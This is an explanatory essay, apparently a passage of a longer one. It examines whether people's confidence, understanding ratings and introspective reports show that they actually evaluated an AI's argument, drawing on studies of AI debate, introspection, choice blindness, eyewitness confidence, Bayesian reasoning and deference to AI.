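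Training may also have mattered. Khan and colleagues recruited 30 people, trained them, and kept the 21 who agreed most with one another and gave the best explanations. These judges then practised on seven batches of questions over five weeks before the main test. The study had no untrained group, so we can't tell how much the training helped. The judges in the COVID-19 debates had much less practice and were overconfident at the top of the scale. But they also had opinions about the subject and no comparable system for verifying quotations, so their lack of practice may not explain the overconfidence.

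The questions and the models may have made the task easier too. The researchers used only questions that everyone who had read the story without a time limit answered the same way. Their models also tended to give up when they had to defend a wrong answer, though the researchers tried to reduce this by changing the instructions. Judges who were rightly confident after reading a half-hearted lie might be wrongly confident if the lie were more skilful.

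In tests with AI judges only, the researchers generated many versions of each argument and kept the most persuasive. This made the judges more accurate in debates, because it helped the side with the right answer more, but less accurate in consultancies, where judges read only one side. If people respond in the same way, one-sided explanations will become harder to judge as models become more persuasive, while debates may become easier. The 94% figure describes trained judges who read both sides with verified quotations, so we can't assume that a chatbot user who feels 75% sure is nearly as reliable.

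### Familiarity and helpfulness

Chatbot users usually see one answer with one explanation. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this situation in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, using hard mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. Their participants had finished secondary school, so they knew enough to read the explanations but usually not enough to check the answers. Each person judged eight AI answers, four of them wrong, and earned a bonus for each correct judgement.

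The researchers measured false trust, the share of a person's accepted answers that were wrong. Someone who accepted answers at random would have a false trust of about 50%. Before seeing the AI's answer, participants said how familiar they were with the problem.

| What people saw | "I know the answer" | "I might solve it with time" | "I cannot solve it" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 29% | 51% | 54% |
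| Answer and summary of the AI's reasoning | 21% | 45% | 48% |
| Answer and full reasoning trace | 33% | 41% | 44% |
| Answer and an argument for it | 33% | 37% | 54% |
| Answer and arguments for and against it | 29% | 36% | 46% |

In every row, false trust rose as people reported knowing less, so these self-reports helped predict how reliable their judgements would be. This is perhaps partly because people gave them before reading the explanation, so a persuasive argument couldn't have inflated them. Asking Ruth what she knew about drug trials before she used the chatbot might have been more informative than asking her afterwards whether she had followed its argument.

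Ruth belongs in the last column, because she could not have answered her question herself. People in that column who read an argument for the AI's answer did no better than if they had accepted answers at random. Even when people said they knew the answer at once, between a fifth and a third of the answers they accepted were wrong. Each condition had only 25 people, so the differences between types of explanation are uncertain.

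Participants also said whether each explanation had helped them understand how the AI reached its answer, which is close to what Ruth meant by "I followed it". When people found a reasoning trace helpful, they accepted 87% of the AI's answers, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they didn't find it helpful, they accepted 36%, and 67% of their judgements were correct.

When people read arguments for and against, the pattern reversed. Their judgements were correct 64% of the time when they found the explanation helpful and 51% when they didn't. A helpful rating therefore seemed to go with worse judgement for one kind of explanation and better judgement for another. With about 200 judgements in each condition, accuracy differences of this size could be due to chance, but the difference in how many answers people accepted after reading a trace is much too large to be.

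We can't tell from this whether people accepted the answers because they felt helped. They may have decided first that an answer was right and then called its explanation helpful. Either way, the rating was good evidence that someone had accepted an answer but poor evidence that the answer was right.

### Different advice, the same rise in confidence

We could treat a rise in confidence as a sign that advice had worked if people became more confident only when the advice made them more accurate. In *It Matters How You Say It*, Sabouri, Saghi and colleagues (2026) tested advice in eight styles. Ninety-eight people judged 40 factual claims, said whether they were unsure, somewhat sure or very sure, and could then ask for advice, which they did 77% of the time.

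One style of advice gave just the most important facts. Another set them out in logical steps, and others used questions, distracting background or obvious absurdities. For the claim that Phil Knight created the company ASICS, for example, the question was how Nike and ASICS were connected. The researchers wrote all the advice themselves, so the study tested AI-like advice rather than a real model's output.

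On average, people's accuracy rose from 56% before advice to 72% afterwards. But their confidence rose after all eight styles of advice, including three that produced no statistically significant gain in accuracy. One of these, the questioning style, didn't improve accuracy at all. People learned after each claim whether they had been right, so they had some chance to notice that this advice wasn't helping.

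People presumably asked for advice when they felt unsure, so their confidence was likely to rise somewhat whatever they read. Each style also had its own five claims, so a style may have looked useless only because its claims were hard. These problems make it difficult to rank the styles, but they matter less for the conclusion that confidence can rise when accuracy doesn't.

Other self-reports tracked accuracy no better. The most popular style, which added distracting background, was one of the three that didn't significantly improve accuracy. The styles that people said made them reflect most included the questioning style and another of the three, which challenged their assumptions. Sabouri and colleagues also found that people spent about 18 seconds longer on claims with the questioning style than with plain facts. They may really have thought harder, but being asked a question doesn't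 give people facts they don't know.

Longer explanations can also make people more confident in an AI's answer, even when the extra length doesn't make the answer more accurate. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, a 2025 study by Steyvers and colleagues that Palod and colleagues cite, found this effect. It also found that people overestimated the accuracy of AI answers that came with the models' usual explanations. A model can lengthen a wrong answer as easily as a right one, though a reader might reasonably expect a longer explanation to contain more evidence.

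### The studies side by side

Confidence was most informative when trained judges could see trustworthy evidence from both sides. The studies differ in their questions, their models and how often the AI was wrong, so the figures below don't give a precise ranking. The first row is closest to Ruth's position, because she also heard from a single adviser on a health question.

| Study | What people judged | What they heard or read | How confidence or trust compared with the truth |
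|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | COVID-19 claims | One AI adviser | Brier score worsened from 0.266 to 0.335 |
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | COVID-19 claims | Two opposing AI advisers | Brier score improved from 0.272 to 0.231 |
| Michael and colleagues, human debate | Questions about unread stories | Two opposing people, with genuine excerpts | ECE of 0.11; 88% right at 95% confidence or more |
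| Michael and colleagues, AI debate | Questions about unread stories | Two copies of GPT-4, with genuine excerpts | ECE of 0.16, almost the same as in AI consultancy (0.17) |
| Khan and colleagues | Questions about unread stories | Two opposing AI advisers, with verified quotations | 94% right at 75% confidence or more |
| Liu and colleagues | Detective stories | Two opposing AI advisers | Accuracy did not rise with confidence |
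| Palod and colleagues | AI answers to exam problems | The answer, alone or with an explanation | False trust was higher when people said they knew less |
| Sabouri and colleagues | Factual claims | Advice in one of eight styles, written by researchers | Confidence rose with every style, accuracy only with some |
| Steyvers and colleagues | AI answers to questions | Shorter or longer explanations | Longer explanations raised confidence without better accuracy |

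## Can people tell what changed their minds?

A person's confidence can be accurate without showing how they reached their conclusion. When Ruth says she changed her mind because the chatbot's reasons were good, she is making a claim about what caused her belief. Psychologists test such claims by changing one detail of what people see or read, measuring whether this affects their opinions, and then asking them whether the detail influenced them.

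### Guessing at causes

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) argued that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgements. On this view, a man explaining why he enjoyed a party considers why people generally enjoy parties, rather than remembering how his enjoyment arose, and answers that he liked the people there. His answer will be right if the real cause was an obvious one, but probably wrong otherwise.

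Their best evidence comes from an experiment by Nisbett and Bellows, in which women read a long file about an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers varied whether the file described the applicant as attractive, gave her an excellent academic record, said she had spilled coffee on the interviewer's desk, or mentioned a serious car accident. They also varied whether the reader expected to meet her. Participants rated the applicant's intelligence, likeability, sympathy and flexibility, and then said how much each of these five details had influenced each rating. The researchers measured each detail's actual average effect by comparing people who had been given it with people who hadn't. Another group, the observers, never saw the file and guessed how such details would influence them.

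| Judgement | Correlation of participants' reports with the real effects | Correlation of participants' reports with observers' guesses |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligence | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Liking | −0.31 | 0.89 |
| Sympathy | 0.14 | 0.84 |
| Flexibility | 0.11 | 0.77 |

Participants were very accurate about intelligence, but so were the observers, since everyone knows that good grades suggest intelligence. On the other judgements both groups were wrong in much the same way. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that participants had been guessing too. They proposed that a correct report is evidence of introspection only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess. Ruth's explanation would probably fail this test. Her brother hasn't read the ten-step argument, but if someone asked him why a person might change her mind after reading it, he would very likely say that she found the reasons convincing.

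People can also be wrong about which part of a text affected them. In another of the studies, 152 students read a scene from John Updike's novel *Rabbit, Run* in which a drunk mother accidentally lets her baby drown. Some read a version without a passage about the baby's messy crib. Leaving the passage out made no detectable difference to how moving people found the scene, but 86% of those who had read it said it had increased the impact.

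Sometimes people don't even know that they changed their minds. Nisbett and Wilson describe a 1973 study by Goethals and Reckman on busing children to integrate schools. High-school students discussed the issue with a student who secretly worked for the researchers and had persuasive arguments ready. Most of those who had supported busing turned against it. When asked what they had first thought, the original supporters on average remembered opposing busing, although the researchers had warned that they would check the answers. Ruth at least knows that she started at 40%, but most people who talk to a chatbot never write down a number.

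### Were the tests fair?

Nisbett and Wilson admitted to looking for situations in which people would be wrong, but said their own predictions were no better than their participants' reports. They also acknowledged that some participants may have denied an influence to avoid looking silly. This is a serious concern for their most famous study, in which 52 passers-by judged the quality of four pairs of stockings. The pairs were identical, but people preferred the far-right pair to the far-left pair by almost four to one. Nobody gave position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied its influence when asked.

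*Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical reply, objects that the stocking study tests whether people know the causes of a decision process, when introspection should be about the process itself. A shopper might accurately describe how she compared the stockings without knowing why she favoured the last pair. This may be a good defence of introspection, but it doesn't help much with Ruth. She can know that she went through the steps one by one, but whether doing so changed her mind is a question about causes.

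Smith and Miller (1978), in a reply summarised on PhilArchive, objected that the theory was unfalsifiable and that some of the statistical tests were inappropriate. They reanalysed the job-applicant experiment and found evidence that people have some access to their own mental processes. Calling the theory unfalsifiable seems too strong, because participants could have refuted it by explaining their own judgments more accurately than the observers did.

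The statistical complaint is stronger. Each correlation in the table is based on only five details, so a correlation of 0.14 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.85 to 0.91. Averages can also hide what individuals know. If the spilt coffee put off half the readers and charmed the other half equally, its average effect would be zero, even if every reader reported her own reaction correctly.

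In *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025) avoided both problems by studying each person's choices separately. Participants made 100 choices between pairs of homes or films that differed on nine attributes, such as size or plot, and then reported how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the choices. Reported and estimated weights correlated on average at 0.80 and 0.86 in two studies of homes and at 0.57 for films. Observers who saw all of a person's choices and were paid for accuracy were clearly worse at judging the weights. So people knew something about their own choices that an observer could not work out.

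This is the best evidence that people can report causes, but the causes were all ordinary reasons for choosing a home or a film, and the researchers had told participants to pay attention to how they chose. Ruth might likewise know that the death rates mattered more to her than the comparison with asthma. But whether she evaluated the argument also depends on influences she wouldn't count as reasons, such as the chatbot's tone or her own hopes, and people in the older studies missed influences of this kind. A researcher also couldn't identify the people with good insight by asking them, because in Morris and colleagues' studies, people's ratings of their own self-insight did not predict their accuracy, which ranged from near perfect to worse than chance.

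### Defending an answer one did not give

It is usually hard to prove that someone's explanation of an opinion is wrong, because nobody knows the real cause. Johansson, Hall and colleagues noted in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (2006) that no experimental programme was continuing Nisbett and Wilson's work, despite its fame. Their group studies choice blindness, in which people fail to notice that someone has swapped their choice for another. If a person then explains a choice she never made, her explanation can't describe how she made it.

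Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried this with moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate 12 statements on a clipboard from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). One statement was that governments ought to be forbidden from large-scale surveillance of e-mail. Some of the statements on the first page were on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants folded the page behind the clipboard, the slip stuck to stronger glue on the back and exposed the opposite statements underneath. The ratings stayed where they were, so someone who had wanted to forbid surveillance now appeared to want to permit it. The experimenter then asked participants to read out three answers, two of them reversed, and explain them.

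Participants corrected just under half of the reversals, usually because they thought they had misread something, and 69% of participants missed at least one of their two. Three raters who did not know the original answers judged the recorded explanations, and they unanimously found that 53% of participants had argued for the opposite of their original view at least once. Even when participants had chosen an end of the scale, they missed 31% of the reversals, and those who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing.

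When asked to explain an answer, participants may have thought they were being asked to defend it, and someone who sees merit on both sides of the surveillance debate can honestly defend either. So the study doesn't show that they were wrong about where their original opinion came from. But they gave coherent reasons that cannot have produced the rating they were explaining. If Ruth's brother asked why she trusts the argument, she could likewise give reasons she thought of only after she was convinced.

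People seem to miss even more swaps when they judge AI answers. In *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026), 50 people chose the better of two AI answers and justified their choices. Four times per person, the justification page showed the rejected answer as the chosen one. People reported only 9% of these swaps. One participant rejected an answer about why Lucifer is called the morning star, then praised it as "specific and accurate" despite its factual errors. However, participants had little at stake and couldn't see both answers while they wrote. Some also noticed more than they reported. Forty percent showed some awareness of the swaps, and some justifications fitted the original choice better than the answer on the page.

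Confidence may sometimes reflect things people don't report. Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, found that people in Argentina were less confident in swapped answers even when they didn't detect the swap. But Hall and colleagues mention an earlier experiment with jam and tea in which undetected swaps didn't affect confidence.

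### Judging the author instead of the argument

How strictly people assess an argument depends partly on whose they think it is. In *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2015) asked 237 people to answer five logic problems and give an argument for each answer. People then saw each problem again, with an answer and argument supposedly from another participant, and could change their minds. On one problem, the researchers credited people with an answer they had not given and presented their real answer and argument as someone else's. Afterwards, 53% said they had noticed. Of the rest, 56% rejected the argument they had written minutes earlier.

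A rate of 56% is close to chance, and the magazine Discover suggests these people may just not have been paying much attention. But they rejected 66% of their own arguments for wrong answers and only 41% of those for right answers, so they were assessing the arguments to some extent. They had apparently been more lenient when they wrote the arguments. Trouche and colleagues think people are generally lenient with arguments for conclusions they accept and thorough with arguments they disagree with. If so, Ruth might have noticed more problems in an argument against the drug.

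*Label Over Logic?* (Nahar, Tripto and colleagues, 2026) tested the influence of an author's identity more directly. The researchers showed 505 people 32 comments on news stories, and half the comments contained a logical fallacy. In one of these, the writer argued that fear of snakes had long saved lives in Nepal, so people should stick to the tradition. Each participant saw either the same author label on every comment or no labels, and rated how logical the comments were from 1 to 5.

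| Label on the comments | Average rating of fallacious comments |
|---|---|
| Written by a human | 3.35 |
| Human with AI assistance | 3.37 |
| AI with human assistance | 2.59 |
| Written by AI | 2.53 |
| No label | 2.40 |

A trustworthy author can be a good reason to believe a fact, but who wrote an argument doesn't affect whether its logic is sound. The authorship labels hardly changed the ratings of sound comments, so they mattered mainly where the reasoning was bad. People were about as confident under one label as under another, so their confidence was no guide to whether a label had affected their ratings. The effect is surprisingly large for a few words, and a replication would be useful. People rated fallacies labelled as AI-written almost as strictly as unlabelled ones, so the result gives no reason to think that they judge a chatbot's arguments more leniently. The risk may be greater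 when a person passes on an AI's argument as their own.

### Believing that one has thought hard

Persuasion researchers call thinking about a message elaboration. Barden and Tormala (2014), in *Elaboration and Attitude Strength*, distinguish actual elaboration, how much someone thought, from perceived elaboration, how much they believe they thought. People who think more about an issue tend to be more certain of their opinion, partly because they take their effort as a sign that the opinion is sound. Believing they have thought hard can therefore make people more certain even when the amount of thought is the same. A researcher could test this by telling some people, regardless of how much they had thought, that they had thought about a message more than most.

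This makes it risky to treat "I thought about it carefully" and "I'm sure" as two separate pieces of evidence. If the first belief helps to produce the second, they will tend to agree even when both are mistaken. Reading ten steps about death rates also takes some effort, and Ruth might count that effort as checking.

In *Thought Confidence as a Determinant of Persuasion*, Petty, Briñol and Tormala (2002) proposed that a thought about a message affects someone's opinion more when they are confident in that thought. They called this self-validation. Greater confidence made people more persuaded when their thoughts about the message were mostly favourable, and less persuaded when their thoughts were mostly unfavourable. The researchers could increase this confidence by having people remember times they had felt sure of their thinking, which has no bearing on the quality of the message.

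Self-validation makes evaluation harder to distinguish from bypassing. Suppose Ruth had wondered whether the patients who filled a prescription were healthier to begin with. She would have been assessing the reasons, and her doubt would have been sensible. She might then have dismissed it because she doesn't trust her own judgement about medicine, or because the chatbot sounded so sure. She could truthfully say that she had thought about the evidence and still not know why she had given her doubt so little weight.

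### What people can report

Nisbett and Wilson accepted that people know a great deal about their own minds, including what they are attending to, what they feel and what they intend. Ruth can know that the phrase "0.71 times the rate" confused her, that she skipped step six, or that she never wondered how the researchers counted time. She can report any of these without knowing what caused her belief.

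Such reports are more useful for ruling evaluation out than for establishing it. If Ruth skipped a step, she can't have assessed it, but even if she read it closely, her assessment may not be what changed her mind. If she doesn't remember thinking about some other influence, that is weaker evidence that it had no effect. In an experiment by Nisbett and Schachter, people who took a dummy pill that they believed would cause palpitations and trembling tolerated four times as much electric current as people who could blame only the shocks for these symptoms. Only 3 of the 12 people interviewed said they had put their symptoms down to the pill. The chatbot's tone could likewise have influenced Ruth without her thinking about it, though she could hardly have checked a study's design that way.

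Nisbett and Wilson expected explanations to become more stereotyped as people forget what they saw, so a researcher would do better to ask Ruth straight away which steps she checked, and how, than to ask later whether she had evaluated the argument. If she said she knew about steroids from her family's asthma but took the Ontario study on trust, the researcher would learn that nothing she did could have caught the error in step seven.

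## What does a high rating tell us about how a belief changed?

Asking people which steps they checked takes time, and many studies ask only for a rating. Suppose Ruth rates her understanding 6 out of 7, or says she is very confident. Her answer is evidence that she evaluated the argument only if people who evaluate arguments give high ratings more often than people who don't. If both groups give them equally often, her answer doesn't help us tell whether she evaluated the argument, even if it is sincere.

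### Two hundred persuaded people

Suppose an AI's argument persuades 200 people, of whom 60 evaluated it and 140 didn't. Of those who evaluated it, 70% report high confidence, as do 55% of the rest.

| | Evaluated the argument | Did not | Total | Share who evaluated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High confidence | 42 | 77 | 119 | 35% |
| Lower confidence | 18 | 63 | 81 | 22% |
| Everyone | 60 | 140 | 200 | 30% |

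In this example, a high rating raises the chance that a person evaluated the argument from 30% to about 35%. People who evaluated the argument are more confident, but most of the confident people did not evaluate it.

Bayes' theorem gives the same result in terms of odds. Writing $E$ for "evaluated", $N$ for "did not" and $H$ for a high rating,

$$\frac{P(E\mid H)}{P(N\mid H)}=\frac{P(H\mid E)}{P(H\mid N)}\times\frac{P(E)}{P(N)}$$

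The first fraction on the right is the likelihood ratio, which measures how strongly the rating favours evaluation. Here it is 0.70/0.55, or about 1.27. The starting odds are 60 to 140, or about 0.43. Multiplying the two gives new odds of about 0.55, which is a probability of about 35%.

To be 90% sure that a confident person had evaluated the argument, we would need a likelihood ratio of 21, meaning that the 60 evaluators were 21 times as likely as the other 140 people to report high confidence. If 70% of the evaluators reported it, only about 3% of the others could, which is fewer than five people. That is hard to believe, because the argument persuaded those 140 people too. Even someone persuaded by the AI's tone now believes the conclusion, and people are often confident about what they believe.

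Collecting more ratings wouldn't help much. If the ratings were independent and each had a likelihood ratio of 1.27, it would take 13 of them to reach a combined ratio of 21. But ratings of confidence, understanding and ease are not independent, since a clear style can raise all three.

The likelihood ratio could even be below 1. *The Self-Consistency Model of Subjective Confidence* (Koriat, 2012) describes an experiment in which people who had to list four reasons for their answer were less confident in it than people who had to list only one. Presumably the people listing four struggled to find the last one and took the difficulty as a sign that their answer might be wrong. Evaluating an argument is also hard and may raise doubts, so it could lower confidence too. If 50% of people who evaluated the argument reported high confidence, compared with 60% of those who didn't, a high rating would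 lower the chance that a person had evaluated it from 30% to 26%.

The result also depends on how common evaluation is. If 180 of the 200 people had evaluated the argument, a confident person would have a 92% chance of being one of them, compared with 90% for someone whose confidence we didn't know. To find the real numbers, a researcher would have to identify who evaluated the argument by some means other than their ratings.

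### Calibrated without evaluating

Even if Ruth's confidence matched how often she was right, that wouldn't necessarily show that she had evaluated the arguments sensibly.

A reader's confidence in an AI's answers can be perfectly calibrated even if she never reads its arguments. Suppose an AI answers 100 medical questions, gives an argument for each answer, and gets 80 right. A reader who knows this record can say she is 80% confident in each answer, and her confidence will match the AI's accuracy.

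A reader who carefully checks every argument can still be overconfident. Suppose she finds no fault with the 80 right answers and catches the mistake in 10 of the 20 wrong ones. When she finds no mistake, she says there is a 99% chance that the AI is right, and when she finds one, she says 1%. She has then said 99% about 90 answers, of which only 80 were right, so she is confidently wrong about the other ten.

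Of the last two readers, one makes the same checks but allows for the mistakes she misses, and the other accepts everything with 99% confidence.

| | Chance she gives that the AI is right | Expected calibration error | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluates, well calibrated | 89% or 0% | 0.00 | 0.09 |
| Evaluates, overconfident | 99% or 1% | 0.09 | 0.10 |
| Doesn't evaluate, well calibrated | 80% every time | 0.00 | 0.16 |
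| Doesn't evaluate, overconfident | 99% every time | 0.19 | 0.20 |

By calibration error alone, the reader who ignores the arguments ties for first place and beats a careful evaluator.

The Brier score does better in this example, but a reader could get a good score without evaluating anything. Suppose the 10 mistakes the evaluator caught were all about drug doses, and another reader knew that this AI always gets doses wrong. He could report 0% confidence in those 10 answers and 89% in the rest, and tie for the best score without reading any of the arguments.

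### What eyewitnesses' confidence can show

Confidence can still be a very good guide to the truth under the right conditions. The best evidence comes from eyewitnesses who try to pick a criminal out of a police lineup. A lineup is usually a set of photographs of one suspect and several "fillers", people the police know to be innocent.

Many American courts tell juries to put little faith in a witness's confidence, with some reason. *The Relationship Between Eyewitness Confidence and Identification Accuracy* (Wixted and Wells, 2017) reports that DNA tests had overturned 349 wrongful convictions since 1989, and that mistaken eyewitnesses had played a part in over 70% of them. One of these witnesses, Jennifer Thompson, told a court in 1985 that she was sure Ronald Cotton had raped her. He spent more than ten years in prison. But when she first picked out his photograph, she hesitated for nearly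 five minutes and said, "I think this is the guy." She became sure only after the police encouraged her.

Wixted and Wells argue that a witness's first statement of confidence is informative if the police run the lineup properly. The lineup should contain only one suspect, who shouldn't stand out from the fillers. The police should warn the witness that the culprit may not be there. The officer in charge shouldn't know who the suspect is, and should record the witness's confidence straight away.

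They pooled 15 experiments of roughly this kind, in which people saw a staged crime and then a lineup. Witnesses who picked the suspect were right 64% of the time when their confidence was 0 to 20 out of 100, and 97% of the time when it was 90 or more. Guessing would usually give 50%. These figures leave out witnesses who picked a filler, because the police would already know those witnesses were wrong.

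The advantage shrinks when the lineup is unfair. In studies where the innocent suspect looked more like the culprit than the fillers did, highly confident witnesses were right only about 66% to 88% of the time. These witnesses may be just as sincere, but an innocent suspect's resemblance to the culprit can also make them confident.

Feedback also raises mistaken witnesses' reported confidence, by about one standard deviation after a remark such as "Good, you identified the suspect". The witnesses misremember having been that confident before the remark. Most deny that it influenced them, but it influences them as much as it does the others.

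Researchers disagree about how much weight to put on a witness's first confidence. Berkowitz, Garrett and colleagues (2020), in *Convicting with confidence?*, point out that we rarely know how sure the witnesses in the DNA cases were at first. Of the 161 cases with trial records, only 34 had witnesses who testified that they had initially been unsure, and hardly any of the original lineups had been recorded. They also cite research in which people who were bad at recognising faces were right only about 60% of the time when they were 100% confident. The two sides still agree on a good deal, and Lindsay, Wixted and colleagues (2025), in *Eyewitness suspect identification*, describe an emerging consensus that the value of confidence depends on how and when the police run the identification test.

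The conditions don't have to be perfect, either. Mickes, Clark and Gronlund (2017) warn against reading "if the lineup is properly run" as "only if the lineup is properly run".

We can also infer something about how a witness reached her answer from a good lineup. The photographs all fit her description, and the officer can't give her a hint, so she has little to rely on except her memory. If she confidently picks the culprit, she probably remembered him. Someone who reaches the right answer after reading an AI's argument may have evaluated the argument, but she may also have trusted the AI or already believed the conclusion. Even if her confidence predicted whether she was right as well as a good witness's does, we would still have to rule out the last two possibilities.

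Researchers who study AI arguments could at least collect users' ratings before the chatbot comments on how well they have understood. A chatbot that tells users they have understood perfectly might affect their ratings, much as an encouraging police officer affects an eyewitness's confidence.

### Confidence follows the crowd

Koriat found a different limit on confidence while studying people's guesses about foreign words. In 1975 he asked people to match pairs of opposites in languages they didn't know, such as *tuun* and *luk*, with English pairs such as "deep" and "shallow". They did slightly better than chance. Oddly, they also had some idea of when they were right, even though they had never heard the languages. They got 54% right when they called their answer a wild guess and 66% when they thought it reasonably likely to be right.

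Koriat thinks they didn't know. On his account, someone facing a question with two possible answers brings to mind perhaps seven considerations, which may be facts, associations or hunches, from a pool that most people share. She picks the answer that most of them support, and her confidence depends on how consistently they support it.

Suppose 70% of the considerations in the pool favour answer A. Someone who draws seven at random will choose A 87% of the time. She has a 33% chance of drawing at least six that favour A, but only a 0.4% chance of drawing at least six that favour B. So people who choose B usually do so by a narrow margin, and feel less sure than people who choose A. None of this depends on which answer is right. If the majority is usually right, confidence will usually correlate with being right, as it did with the foreign words.

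To separate the two, Koriat needed questions that most people get wrong. In *Subjective Confidence in One's Answers* (2008), he gave 41 people 105 general-knowledge questions, including many chosen because they were deceptive. The correlation between confidence and being right was 0.47 on questions that most people got right and −0.24 on questions that most people got wrong. On the second group, people tended to be more confident when they were wrong.

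A later analysis of 36 of these questions found that people's confidence was closer to the share of other people who gave the same answer than to their own accuracy. Their confidence was 7 percentage points higher than that share and about 12 points higher than their accuracy.

These people were answering from memory, so applying the model to arguments is a guess, but it suggests a worrying prediction. A long argument gives a reader many new considerations, all on the same side. When Ruth asks herself whether the drug would help, most of what she thinks of will have come from the chatbot and will favour the drug. Because her considerations agree, she will feel confident, whether or not she assessed any of them.

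When few readers can find the flaw in an argument, most are likely to misjudge it. For example, judges were usually wrong when a single AI adviser defended a wrong answer about COVID-19. Koriat's results suggest that confidence may be least trustworthy when most people are wrong.

### What if trusting the AI was reasonable?

A defender of Ruth could say that we are expecting too much of her. On this view, if a source is much more reliable than she is, she should simply believe it, and she isn't at fault for not evaluating the argument.

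Lange (2025) sets out the "track-record" argument for this view in *Epistemic Deference to AI*. Suppose an AI is right about 80 of 100 two-answer questions, and Ruth alone would be right about 60. If their mistakes are unrelated, they will disagree on 44 questions, and the AI will be right on 32 of those. Ruth would get 80 right by always following the AI, but only 70 if she went with her own opinion in half of the disagreements.

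Hardwig claims that it is sometimes rational to refuse to think for oneself. On his view, a patient who gets conflicting medical opinions shouldn't read up on the problem and diagnose himself.

The objection is right about Ruth's rationality, but her high rating still doesn't show that she evaluated the argument, and on the objection's own account she didn't. Her sense of having understood the argument also doesn't show whether the chatbot had earned her trust. If one chatbot was right 95% of the time and another 55%, it would be sensible to defer only to the first. But their arguments could be equally clear, and Ruth could rate her understanding of both at 6 out of 7.

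Ruth's confidence in "yes" rose from 40% to 80%, and we can work out how reliable the chatbot would have to be for a bare "yes" to justify that rise. Suppose it is equally reliable whether the true answer is yes or no. If it is right 70% of the time on questions like hers, a bare "yes" should have taken her to about 61%. To justify 80%, it would have to be right about 86% of the time. If Ruth has no grounds for thinking it is that reliable, some of her confidence must have come from the text of an argument she couldn't check.

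A layperson can't easily establish that a source is this reliable. Hardwig admits that someone who can't judge an expert's reasons can't really judge whether the person is an expert either, beyond spotting a few obvious quacks. He can ask his doctor to recommend a cardiologist, but then he is relying on his doctor. Nguyen calls a subject a "cognitive island" if it takes expertise to recognise its experts and it isn't linked to another subject where outsiders can test them. Car repair isn't a cognitive island, because anyone can see whether the car starts. Ruth's question is closer to one, because she will never see whether the drug prolonged her father's life. She could test the chatbot on medical questions whose answers she can look up, but it might not be as good at interpreting drug studies.

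Lange thinks people shouldn't simply replace their own reasons with an AI's answer, even when the AI is more reliable than they are. One worry is that an AI doesn't hesitate or show self-doubt as a human expert might, so users may not notice when it is out of its depth. On Lange's view, users should generally defer to an AI with a well-established advantage, but hold back in four situations:

- the question lies outside the area where someone has validated the AI;
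- there is evidence that it is biased or keeps making the same errors;
- a comparably reliable person or AI disagrees;
- the user knows something relevant that the AI probably didn't consider.

Ruth could ask about all four without understanding step seven. A researcher who wanted to know whether her trust was reasonable would do better to ask her about those four than about how well she followed the argument.

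### Refusing to be persuaded

Some people protect themselves by doing the opposite of what Ruth did. The blogger Scott Alexander defends them in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness*, a Slate Star Codex essay first published in 2013. As a young man he read Immanuel Velikovsky, who rewrote ancient history, and found him obviously correct. Then he found the rebuttals obviously correct, and then the replies to the rebuttals. He escaped this cycle only by reading other cranks. They all seemed to have proved their theories, but the theories contradicted one another, so at least some of the proofs had to be wrong. He concluded that he couldn't tell good arguments from bad ones in ancient history, and decided to believe the professors.

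His reasoning also uses a likelihood ratio, though he applies it to whether a conclusion is true. If false arguments sound as convincing as true ones, the ratio is 1, and a convincing argument is no reason to change one's mind. When Ruth went from 40% to 80%, she treated the argument as if it were six times as likely to convince her if the drug worked as if it didn't. Suppose such arguments would actually convince her 90% of the time if the drug worked and 60% of the time if it didn't. The ratio would then be 1.5, and she should have stopped at 50%.

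Alexander says that when someone presents him with a new theory of the Bronze Age, he agrees that it makes complete sense and then refuses to believe it. He would presumably give the argument a high rating for understanding. So a high rating doesn't necessarily mean that a belief changed, let alone that it changed because the person evaluated the argument.

Someone who follows this policy and ignores every argument he can't rebut will ignore sound ones too. If the chatbot had cited a good randomised trial, Ruth would have stayed at 40% and her father might have missed a useful drug. On Slate Star Codex, Alexander acknowledges a larger drawback, that only people who take strange arguments seriously can find out that something everyone believes is wrong. He therefore limits the policy to subjects that he knows little about and in which arguments are notoriously deceptive.

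It also works only for someone who has a better source to consult. Alexander had professors of archaeology, and Ruth could ask her father's doctor. A person with nobody to ask would be left with their earlier belief, which may have been no better supported than the argument.

### Are low ratings more informative?

In the example of the 200 people, a high rating raised the chance that a person had evaluated the argument by about 5 percentage points, and a lower rating reduced it by about 8. The changes differ because the two groups together must average 30%, so the smaller group, those who gave lower ratings, must be further from that average. The difference between the two changes grows if people rate themselves generously. For example, if 90% of evaluators and 85% of the others report high confidence, a high rating raises the chance from 30% to only 31%, while a lower one reduces it to 22%.

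Eyewitness confidence shows a similar asymmetry. Wixted and Wells say that a hesitant identification is error-prone however well the police ran the lineup, whereas a confident one is reliable only in good conditions. Berkowitz and colleagues, who dispute much of what other researchers say about confidence, accept that low initial confidence may be a warning sign of error. This makes sense if outside influences mostly raise confidence, as encouragement from the police does.

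Low confidence is a poor sign that someone failed to evaluate an argument. A reader might be unsure because she skimmed it, or because she read it closely and noticed that step six covers only one year. Her rating would be the same in both cases.

A person's report that they didn't understand a particular step is much more useful. Suppose 5% of the 60 evaluators and 40% of the other 140 people say they didn't follow the most important step. That is 3 evaluators and 56 others, so the chance that someone who says this evaluated the argument is about 5%, down from 30%. These numbers are invented too, but a large difference is plausible because it is hard to assess a step without following it. If Ruth had told her brother that she didn't follow the comparison in step seven, he could have been fairly sure that she had taken it on trust, and they could have asked the doctor about it.

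## What tests would show evaluation better than a self-report?

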